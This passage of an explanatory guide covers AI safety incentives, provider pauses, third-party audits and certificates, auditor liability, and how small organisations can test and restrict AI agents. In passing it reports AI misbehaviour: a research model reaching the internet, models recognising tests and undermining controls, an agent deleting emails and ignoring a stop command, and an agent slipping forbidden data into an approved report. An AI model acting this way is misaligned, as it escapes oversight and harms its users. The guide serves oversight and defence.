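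The 2023 paper deals with performance. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) adds safety and a regulator that sets minimum levels of it. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each party's cost is the square of the amount it adds. The next table uses these assumptions, with revenue split equally in every row and all figures in arbitrary units. The first and last rows are the paper's examples, and the middle two follow from its formulas.

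| Minimum safety level | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49, on specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 1, on specialist only | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 on generalist, 1 on specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without regulation, final safety is 0.50. A rule that requires the specialist to reach 0.49 lowers final safety to 0.49, even though the product already exceeds that level. The generalist knows that the specialist must meet the requirement regardless, so it stops investing in safety and leaves all the work to the specialist. In the paper's own version of this case, the parties renegotiate the revenue split after the rule is introduced. Final safety is again 0.49, and the generalist takes 88% of the revenue, leaving the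 specialist with no profit.

A high minimum on the specialist alone produces a safe product, but the specialist earns nothing from it. With a minimum on each party, the product is equally safe and both earn more than they did without regulation. Each would have agreed to invest more if the other did too, but neither could trust the other to keep the agreement, and regulation makes it binding. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every simple game of this kind where the parties share revenue, some weak rule on the specialist alone backfires. The range of rules that backfire is wider when the generalist takes a larger share. They also solved 49,686 games in a more complex version with both performance and safety, and again found backfiring, which occurred with rules set just below the unregulated level of safety.

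The drop from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, and the figures are not empirical estimates. The change in who does the work is larger and probably matters more to a small vendor. Vendors usually pay the model provider a fixed price for use, though, rather than sharing revenue. The model also assumes that safer products earn more, which is doubtful when customers can't see the difference. It leaves out liability and harm to outsiders, and it treats safety as a single quantity to which either party can add, although a vendor's refund policy can't make up for missing safety training. The model gives a reason to be wary of laws that place every duty on deployers, but it doesn't measure how much damage such laws would do.

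### What model providers have done

Recent actions by OpenAI and Anthropic bear on their incentives. In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* that OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in some of its training. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains its leading models without live internet access.

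Stopping work on its best models for eleven days must have hurt OpenAI, which has close competitors. The pauses are therefore better evidence that OpenAI will sometimes put safety ahead of speed than a published promise would be. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it acted out of conscience, fear of regulators or concern for its reputation. For a small customer, the kind of danger matters more than the motive. A model that escapes its test environment could cause a scandal or worse, and OpenAI would suffer along with everyone else, but it loses almost nothing when a model gives a false answer about a tenant's deposit.

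In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause even if its competitors did not. This was one of the complaints behind a statement organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, November 2026). The statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning others against it. The signers included both safety researchers and people who want faster AI development, and the Center had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

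The number of signatures is evidence of how widely people distrust the company, but much weaker evidence about its safety work. Few signers can have examined how Anthropic filters prompt injection, and the statement was about larger dangers. The withdrawn commitment matters more. A company that pauses alone bears all the losses from the delay, while its competitors carry on and may cause the same harm anyway. This gives any company a reason to abandon such a promise when it becomes expensive to keep. A small organisation should therefore give little weight to a voluntary promise a provider can withdraw, and more to one the provider would have to pay for breaking.

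Anthropic described some of these pressures in October 2026, in the filing it made to American regulators before its public share offering. The risk section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. In it, Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic also said a catastrophe could harm the public and cause losses beyond what insurers can cover, and that additional safety testing could affect its competitive position.

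The length of the list proves little, because investors have a harder time suing a company over a risk it has disclosed. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. Still, the remark about testing is useful because it describes the same conflict as the $1 million precaution: the company pays for the test and the delay, and other people receive much of the benefit. The warning about catastrophic losses also raises the possibility of a harm too large for even a very rich company to pay for.

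### Companies too poor to pay

Economists call a party *judgment-proof* when it can't pay in full for the harm it causes. Such a party has too little reason to take care, because it can't lose more than it owns. Suppose it spends x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) of causing a loss L. If its assets A are less than L, it will try to minimise x + p(x)A, but the best outcome for everyone requires it to minimise x + p(x)L. Low assets therefore affect its incentives in much the same way as a liability cap.

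A recruitment software vendor with $200,000 in assets might have a 10% chance of causing a $2 million loss. A $50,000 precaution that halved that chance would prevent $100,000 of expected loss, but only $10,000 of that would come out of the vendor's own assets, so the vendor has no financial reason to take it. Shavell points out that a negligence rule works better here than strict liability. Under strict liability, a vendor with $600,000 in assets would save only $30,000 by taking the precaution. If taking it frees the vendor from liability, as under a negligence rule, the vendor avoids $60,000 of expected payments, and the $50,000 is worth spending. The vendor with $200,000 would avoid only $20,000, so it would still have no financial reason to take the precaution.

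Character.AI, which runs companionship chatbots, was once worth more than $1 billion. It faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, and it announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December, it announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, or about 3% of $1 billion. A court still had to approve the sale. If claims against such a company came to $100 million and the sale were the only source of money, claimants would receive about a third of what it owed them, before bankruptcy costs.

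None of this proves that Character.AI took too little care because it expected never to pay. Incentives depend on what a company expects when it makes its decisions, and a company worth $1 billion has a great deal to lose. But a vendor that could pay a claim when the harm happened may be unable to by the time of the judgment, so a small organisation whose vendor has promised to cover its losses should check the vendor's finances as well as the wording of the promise.

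Small organisations are often judgment-proof. A charity with £40,000 in reserves may hold confidential files on 3,000 people, and if an agent sends those files to a stranger, the harm could far exceed what the charity can pay. Its staff may be as careful as anyone, but the threat of a lawsuit gives them little extra reason to be, and the people harmed may recover very little from the charity alone.

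One remedy is to hold a richer party liable for harm caused by a poorer one if the richer party has some control over the risk, as a large contractor may be liable for its subcontractor. For AI, the richer party would often be the model provider. This would give injured people someone who can pay, and give the provider more reason to take care. But the provider would probably raise its prices, and might refuse customers whose work looked risky, including some that use AI carefully. Shavell also considers barring firms with assets below a certain level, but this would exclude some whose work does more good than harm. Compulsory insurance makes firms more careful when the insurer can see how careful they are and charge accordingly; otherwise it may reduce care further.

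*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) explains that safety regulation can work where liability fails, because a company does not need large assets to follow a rule before an accident happens. This matters most for catastrophes, where even the largest model providers may be unable to pay full damages. By contrast, a provider could easily pay for the loss from a false refund promise. If it has little reason to prevent that loss, the cause is usually the liability cap or the small chance that anyone will claim.

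## What third-party audits and certificates tell a small organisation

A model provider can charge for taking extra care only if customers can tell that the care is real. A small organisation can't check this itself, but it may be able to rely on somebody who has. In a *third-party audit*, an independent body examines a company and reports what it finds. The auditor may look at how a model provider manages safety, how well a company protects its data, or how a finished product behaves. If a vendor tells a letting agency that its chatbot is "independently audited", the agency needs to know which of these the auditor examined, because a company can do well on one and badly on another.

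| What the auditor examines | Who pays | Auditor's access | What a small customer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider's safety practices | Donors, the auditor itself or the provider | Unreleased models, internal records, some staff | Public reports, often with redactions |
| Information security of a provider or vendor | The company examined | Policies, records and systems | A confidential report, usually on request |
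| Finished product built on a model | The vendor | The working product and its documents | A certificate, and the details if the vendor shares them |

### Audits of a model provider's safety practices

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts with access to confidential information check the leading AI developers' safety and security claims. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour such as false medical information, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction. An organisation with no AI experts could then use a shared assessment, and developers with higher standards could win business by passing it. The paper's authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, all of which assess AI or arrange assessments, so some of them have an interest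 in the proposal being adopted.

Audits differ in how much the auditor takes on trust, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear. At AAL-1, the best practice when they wrote, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more confidential material, relies less on the company's statements and examines the whole company. At AAL-3, the auditor would take still less on trust, and at AAL-4 the auditor could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible for now, so even a good audit can't yet rule out deception by the company.

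Evaluators' access has widened since January. Six staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, now have employee-like access at Anthropic, which announced the arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). They work in Anthropic's offices and use much the same internal tools as its own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, and it decides what falls within them.

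The effect of such redactions varies a good deal. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR stated that they had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose this removal, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

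When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic declined to hand over the missing material. Pip White, its head for the UK and Ireland, replied that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). If the committee can't see the redacted evidence, a letting agency can't either, so it has to decide whether it trusts METR.

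### OpenAI's four assessors

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this misses damage a model can do inside the company long before release, and that many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo, which tests models for hidden misbehaviour, argues that final tests could not have caught a recent case in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

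On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with four outside organisations. The table below draws on those organisations' own announcements and on the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months, two public reports |
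| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and reward; later, its monitoring | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar faults | Six weeks from early December, one public report |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

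OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask Apollo Research to delay publication. Apollo has said that OpenAI may ask it to remove even the evidence behind a conclusion, though not merely because the finding is unfavourable. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something in conversation, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

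Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but has agreed not to publish results about it, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will report which requests OpenAI turned down.

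Delays in reporting matter to customers because models don't last long. Fable 5 lasted three months, so a report published two months after its launch would have been up to date for only a few weeks.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics think the agreements fall well short of that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Transluce agrees that its own access is not comparable to an employee's.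 An assessor with narrow access can find a fault but can't easily show that there are no others, so a clean report from a six-week pilot is much weaker evidence than a bad one would be.

### Who pays the evaluators

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and office space. METR relies on donations, and the companies it assesses have given it access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, to embed evaluators. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better than its own money, and adds that Accenture is the biggest user of Anthropic's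 programming tool. Accenture therefore has two commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the company it evaluates, the funding and its use of the tool, and Anthropic has been open about the funding.

Auditors can have social as well as financial ties to the companies they assess. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, and quotes its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre shared with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to step aside. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given them. The last objection is the hardest to answer. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank doesn't have the power to remove its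 examiners.

METR's published work still gives some reason for confidence. It found that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research. NPR reports that the finding alarmed people in the field. But Anthropic broadly agreed with the conclusions, so the episode doesn't show what would happen if METR found something the company disputed. METR has also been modest about its role, and once wrote that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything.

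Very little of this work concerns a letting agency's chatbot. OpenAI's first assessments cover models being trained and used inside OpenAI, and METR's November report was about the pace of research. A small organisation has good reason to want someone to check whether models undermine their own safeguards, but it won't learn from the results how its chatbot handles questions about deposits. Brundage and colleagues designed their audits for developers, excluding companies that only deploy a model. They expect separate checks of particular uses, but argue that a product audit is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

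### Security reports and the controls they leave to the customer

When a software vendor says it has had an audit, it often means a SOC 2 report. For this report, an accountant examines how a company protects its systems and its customers' data, under rules set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company chooses and pays the accountant. In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the company had designed suitable controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually three months to a year.

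Auditors test controls partly by sampling. If a company's policy is to close departing employees' user accounts the same day, but it misses 5% of them, an auditor who checks 25 departures has a 28% chance of finding no failures (0.95²⁵). A clean report therefore can't rule out occasional failures, though it is good evidence that a control works most of the time.

SOC 2 reports also list "complementary user entity controls", which are the things the customer must do for the provider's controls to work. The customer usually has to decide who gets an account, keep passwords safe and remove people who leave. If a bookkeeping firm leaves a former temp's login active, the temp can still read clients' files, however good the provider's security is. Small organisations are probably more likely than large ones to miss this part of the report, which may take up a page or two near the end of a very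 long document.

A vendor can leave its own suppliers' controls out of its audit report if it says so. A dental practice might read an audit report that found no problems with its booking software and learn nothing about the model provider that processes the patients' messages. The practice should look for a list of "subservice organisations" in the report and ask the vendor what it knows about each.

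In the May 2025 version of its services agreement for business customers, OpenAI states that an independent auditor has evaluated the design and effectiveness of its security controls. It promises a copy of the latest reports, up to once a year, to any customer that asks in writing. The reports are confidential, so a charity could show them to its own staff or to a contractor who needed them, but not to a client. If the dental practice uses the model only through a vendor, it has no agreement with OpenAI and so no right to request them. OpenAI also warns in the agreement that its beta services, which are unfinished, have not had the same auditing.

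These audits don't show whether a chatbot's answers are accurate, because an accountant who checks OpenAI's passwords and backups has no reason to test them.

### How a vendor gets an AIUC-1 certificate

AIUC-1 is closer to what most small organisations want to know, because it covers how a particular AI agent behaves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched it in 2025. It has more than 50 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. The requirements include safeguards against prompt injection, tests for false answers, a plan for when the agent fails and named people who answer for it.

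The vendor first chooses which agent to submit. Sigman (2026) describes the next steps in *What is AIUC-1?* and says the process usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC compares the vendor's policies and safeguards with the requirements, then helps the vendor fill the gaps. It then attacks the agent with prompt injections and tries to make it give false answers, leak data or misuse its tools. Finally, an outside audit firm reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. Sigman works for Schellman, which was the first firm to do these audits and earns money from them.

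AIUC issues the certificate, repeats the technical tests every quarter and requires a new review every year. A small organisation can look up a vendor for free in a public register run by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit. Since June 2026, vendors listed in the register have been able to display the certificate there. But the Alliance helped to develop AIUC-1, so the listing confirms that the certificate exists but adds little independent assurance.

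These tests could have caught some of the ordinary failures, such as an agent inventing a refund policy (a false answer) or deleting a father's or son's records (misuse of a tool). They would probably have missed the recruitment product's bias, which shows only across many applicants.

The certificate's value also depends on the vendor's choices. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, which one to certify, and which tools and data to include. A company with five agents could certify only the best-behaved one and put the badge on its home page. Zeltser also warns that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society areas, and that a written policy against harmful answers doesn't prove the agent follows it.

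ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. An accredited certification body checks whether a company has policies for AI, assigns responsibility, assesses risks and corrects mistakes. It does not test whether a particular chatbot gives correct answers. A careful company can hold the certificate and still sell a bad product, though it's more likely to notice and fix it. Zeltser therefore suggests looking for both certificates. One advantage of ISO 42001 is that outside bodies accredit its certifiers, whereas AIUC accredits the auditors for its own standard. But readers have to buy the ISO standard, as arc42's *AIUC-1* notes, while AIUC publishes its requirements online.

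### Would sharing the losses keep AIUC honest?

AIUC writes the standard, helps vendors meet it, tests them, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified vendors, including the AI voice company ElevenLabs. The security specialist Zack Korman, whom Zeltser cites, argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. If AIUC were stricter, it would certify fewer agents and sell less insurance. Schellman, like any other audit firm, has a milder version of the same problem, because the vendor picks its auditor and can switch to a more lenient one the next year. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies took fees from the companies they rated and gave many of them ratings that were too high.

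AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on bad agents. In *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025), chief executive Rune Kvist says that insurance creates a financial incentive to reduce risk, and compares AIUC's work to the crash tests that car insurers developed. This distinguishes AIUC from the credit-rating agencies, which did not have to repay investors when a bond they had rated highly defaulted.

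Whether AIUC has a financial reason to refuse to certify a risky agent depends on how much of each insured loss it bears. Suppose it can earn $60,000 a year from a vendor whose careless agent has a 10% chance of causing an insured loss of $1 million. If AIUC had to pay the whole loss, certifying the agent would cost it $100,000 on average, more than it would earn. If other insurers carried 80% of the loss, AIUC's expected cost would fall to $20,000, and it would make $40,000 on average by certifying the agent. In this example, AIUC has a financial reason to refuse only if it bears more than 60% of the loss. Goldman reports that AIUC works with insurance partners, so it may well bear less than that.

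But those partners have their own money at stake. If certified agents caused unusually large losses, they would probably charge more or stop accepting the certificates, and AIUC would lose its business. This protection works best for large losses that lead to claims, such as a leaked client database. It does little for an applicant whom the software wrongly ranked eleventh, who will probably never know, or for a loss the policy doesn't cover. It does nothing when a certified vendor has no insurance.

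An AIUC-1 certificate is still useful despite the conflict of interest, because an agent that has withstood several rounds of attack is probably safer than one that nobody has attacked. But AIUC also helps the vendor fix the gaps it later tests for. American law restricts that combination for auditors of listed companies by barring them from much of their clients' consulting work. A small organisation should give more weight to the record of what AIUC tested and how the agent performed than to the fact that it passed. The price an insurer charges the vendor might be even more informative, because a certificate doesn't distinguish a barely adequate agent from an excellent one, but customers seldom see that price.

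### Suing the auditor

Suppose a charity chooses an AI agent because an auditor certified it, but the auditor missed an obvious fault and the agent deletes the charity's client records. The vendor hired the auditor, so the charity has no contract with the auditor and would have to sue it for negligence. Courts in the United States and Britain have long been reluctant to hold auditors liable to everyone who relies on their work.

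In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), the accounting firm Touche, Niven had certified the accounts of Fred Stern & Company, a rubber importer that was in fact insolvent. The firm knew that Stern would show the accounts to lenders and supplied 32 copies. It did not know that Ultramares would be one of those lenders. Ultramares lost money when Stern collapsed, but New York's highest court rejected its claim for negligence. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The court allowed a new trial on fraud, so an auditor that certifies something it does not genuinely believe may still have to pay.

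The House of Lords reached a similar result in *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990). Caparo had bought shares in Fidelity, an electronics company, and then taken it over, relying on audited accounts that Caparo said overstated profits. The judges held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty of care. The law required the audit so that shareholders as a body could supervise the company, not so that investors could decide what to buy. To establish a duty, an investor would normally have to show the auditor knew that its statement would reach the investor, or a group the investor belonged to, for a particular transaction, and that the investor would probably rely on it.

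Both cases were about company accounts, but a court would probably reason similarly about an AI audit that thousands of unknown customers relied on. The charity would have a better chance in the many American states where an auditor can owe a duty to a limited group that it knows will receive its report. It could also argue that a product certificate, unlike a company's yearly accounts, exists to persuade customers. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* magazine after she slipped in shoes that carried the magazine's seal. But she was physically injured, and courts are generally less willing to compensate people who have lost only money.

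A certificate may be more useful to the charity if somebody sues it. Nobody yet knows how much care courts will expect from organisations that deploy AI, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that a credible audit can help show that a deployer chose responsibly. The audit helps only if it covered the risk that led to the lawsuit. A charity that relied on a SOC 2 report can show that it thought about data security, but not that it asked whether the agent might delete the wrong file.

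### After the model changes

An audit describes a system as it was on particular dates. Brundage and colleagues warn that its conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, as the model, the software around it or its users change. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to withdraw the finding automatically once an important assumption no longer holds.

AIUC's quarterly tests help, but a vendor can change its agent's model between them. Suppose AIUC had tested an agent on 1 September 2026, while it ran on Fable 5, and the vendor had switched to Fable 5.1 a week later. The next test would have been due in December, by which time Fable 5.2 would have been out. For nearly three months, the agent would have run on a model that no one had tested in that product. The September results could have overstated some risks and understated others, because Fable 5.1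 was safer than Fable 5 in some respects and less safe in others.

A model update affects an ISO 42001 certificate less, because a company can keep the same management processes when it changes models, though those processes should include testing the new one. As a SOC 2 report ages, a vendor may offer a "bridge letter" saying that its controls haven't materially changed since the audit. The vendor, not the auditor, writes the letter, and it covers security controls, so the vendor could truthfully sign one the day after replacing the model.

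Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the AIUC-1 audit covered, and to request evidence from the latest quarterly test, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. A vendor should be able to answer in one email. If it can't name the model version that AIUC tested, the customer can't tell whether the certificate applies to the product it is about to buy.

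## What a small organisation can test and limit itself

A certificate can't show whether a chatbot gets a letting agency's own deposit rules right, or how much harm a wrong answer would do. An agency with no safety team can still test the answers and limit the harm. Roughly in order of value for money, it can choose a use in which mistakes do little harm, restrict what the model may do, require approval for high-stakes actions, test the product on its own cases, keep logs, stay on a fixed model version and prepare to switch the system off. Choosing a safe use and restricting permissions cost little, and they limit the damage from any failure, including unforeseen ones. Testing takes longer and finds only the failures the tests cover.

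### Cheap mistakes and narrow permissions

An organisation's expected yearly loss is the number of uses multiplied by the failure rate and the average cost of a failure. Suppose a model handles 2,000 messages a year for a letting agency and gets one in 200 wrong, or ten a year. If it sorts emails into folders and each mistake wastes £1 of someone's time, the agency loses £10. If it tells tenants how much of their deposit they will get back and each mistake costs £300, the agency loses £3,000. To cut that to £10 with a better model, the agency would need a failure rate 300 times lower.

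Mistakes also do less harm when someone can undo them, which isn't possible with an email already sent to a stranger. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers who work with AI agents, recommends checkpoints that let people reverse an agent's actions, so that they don't have to catch every problem beforehand. A charity that wants to remove duplicate client records could have its agent move them to a holding folder for 30 days. If the agent mistook a father's and son's records for duplicates, a volunteer could then move the missing record back.

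Permissions work best when software enforces them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without asking, and continued when she told it to stop. If its account had only allowed it to read email, it couldn't have deleted any messages.

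Yan also ran an experiment with 113 Americans who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions. People who had to approve or block every action blocked 60% of the unrequested ones. People in another group first set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They blocked only 40%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. The "never" rules stopped all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered.

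The experiment may exaggerate the danger, because no real money was at stake and some participants may have been happy to add $12 of travel insurance. It still suggests that an organisation should remove any permission the agent doesn't need, even if the agent would ask before using it. It is safest to remove the permission in the email or database account, because when Yan used a language model to work out which tools a "never" rule covered, it missed 14% of them.

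### Whether the person approving an action catches the mistake

Some actions are risky but too useful to forbid, such as paying refunds or sending letters. The usual safeguard is to have a person approve each one, but recent experiments show that people often approve actions they shouldn't.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's programming tool and researchers replaced one routine approval request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for that check, and the testers had none of their own files at risk, so people may do better at work. But users also approve 97% of individual requests in ordinary use, according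 to Anthropic's data. They reject 39% of the plans the tool shows them before it starts, so a small organisation may do better to review one plan than fifty separate steps.

Reviewers also need to see what an action will do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks to send a report to an approved auditor. The request looks harmless, but the agent has filled the report with raw invoices that the user said must not leave the firm. In the paper's experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary approval message, they approved 55% of the unsafe requests. When they also saw the exact details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps, they approved 32.5%. With a version that described the combined effect in one statement, they approved 24%, though the difference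 between 32.5% and 24% could be chance.

The fuller display made people slightly more cautious about harmless requests, and they approved 86% of them instead of 92%. The median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, so 1,000 approvals a year would take about nine hours instead of under five. The extra time is worth spending on refunds but not on sorting email. In real use, far fewer than half of requests would be unsafe, and people would probably pay less attention.

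Knowledge of the subject matters too. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong cell of a table, but only 31% of errors that they could spot only by understanding the rules for what to count. A temp could probably spot a misspelt name in a letter about a deposit but might easily miss an unlawful deduction. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. A bonus for the most accurate checkers made no clear difference, and people made fewer corrections when they had to supply the right figure themselves. An agency should therefore give the job to a colleague who knows the rules and doesn't much trust the chatbot, and should make rejecting an answer as easy as approving it.

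Experts also miss errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training, diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Those who received correct advice scored 84.9%, while those whose advice contained planted errors in three cases scored 73.3%. In a later trial with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, scores rose by 7.6 percentage points when doctors were shown how reliable each piece of advice was likely to be. The results were more encouraging in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, where cardiologists who oversaw a medical model usually spotted the facts it had invented, and the cardiologists and model together made fewer errors overall.

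Reviewers can't always tell when they have missed something. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced faults. Participants readily found faults that made a check fail visibly, but often missed silent ones and still felt highly confident. A small organisation can add its own visible warnings, for example by having the software flag any refund above £200 or any letter to a new address.

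### How much a clean test proves

Suppose an agency asks its chatbot n questions and gets n correct answers. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small.

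| Tests with no failures | Highest likely failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures that rate would cause in 20,000 uses a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 2,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 600 |
| 300 | 1% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |

These are upper limits, not predictions. A chatbot that passes 300 tests may never fail in use, but one that fails 1% of the time would also pass all 300 about one time in 20. If one of the 300 answers is wrong, the limit rises to about 1.6%. If the agency corrects the fault, it needs new questions for the retest, because the chatbot will have been adjusted to pass the old ones.

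IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, suggests at least 30 to 50 test prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Those numbers are enough to find common faults, but they can't rule out rare ones. An agent that wiped the client database once in 1,000 runs would pass 300 tests about three times in four, so the charity should take away the agent's power to delete before it starts testing. The guide also says roughly 10,000 prompts are enough to detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence, but this figure is too low, and the correct one is about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is only 63%.

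### Where real use differs from the tests

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If an agency writes 30 questions and rewords each ten times, it has 300 prompts but may learn little more than it would from 30, which puts the limit nearer 10% than 1%. Staff also tend to write tidy questions, while tenants misspell words, ask three things at once and leave out the address. The tests should include every language that tenants write in. After a challenge in which participants tried to extract private data from simulated applications, IMDA (2026) observed that applications may perform inconsistently across languages.

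The person who marks the answers can also miss mistakes. If the marker notices only 31% of wrong answers, as in the hardest part of Beck and colleagues' experiment, 300 tests with no recorded failures are still consistent with a failure rate of about 3.2%. The agency should write down each correct answer before it runs the test, so the marker can compare against it.

None of this arithmetic applies to prompt injection, because an attacker doesn't choose messages at random. If one odd wording in a million works, an attacker who finds it will use it every time.

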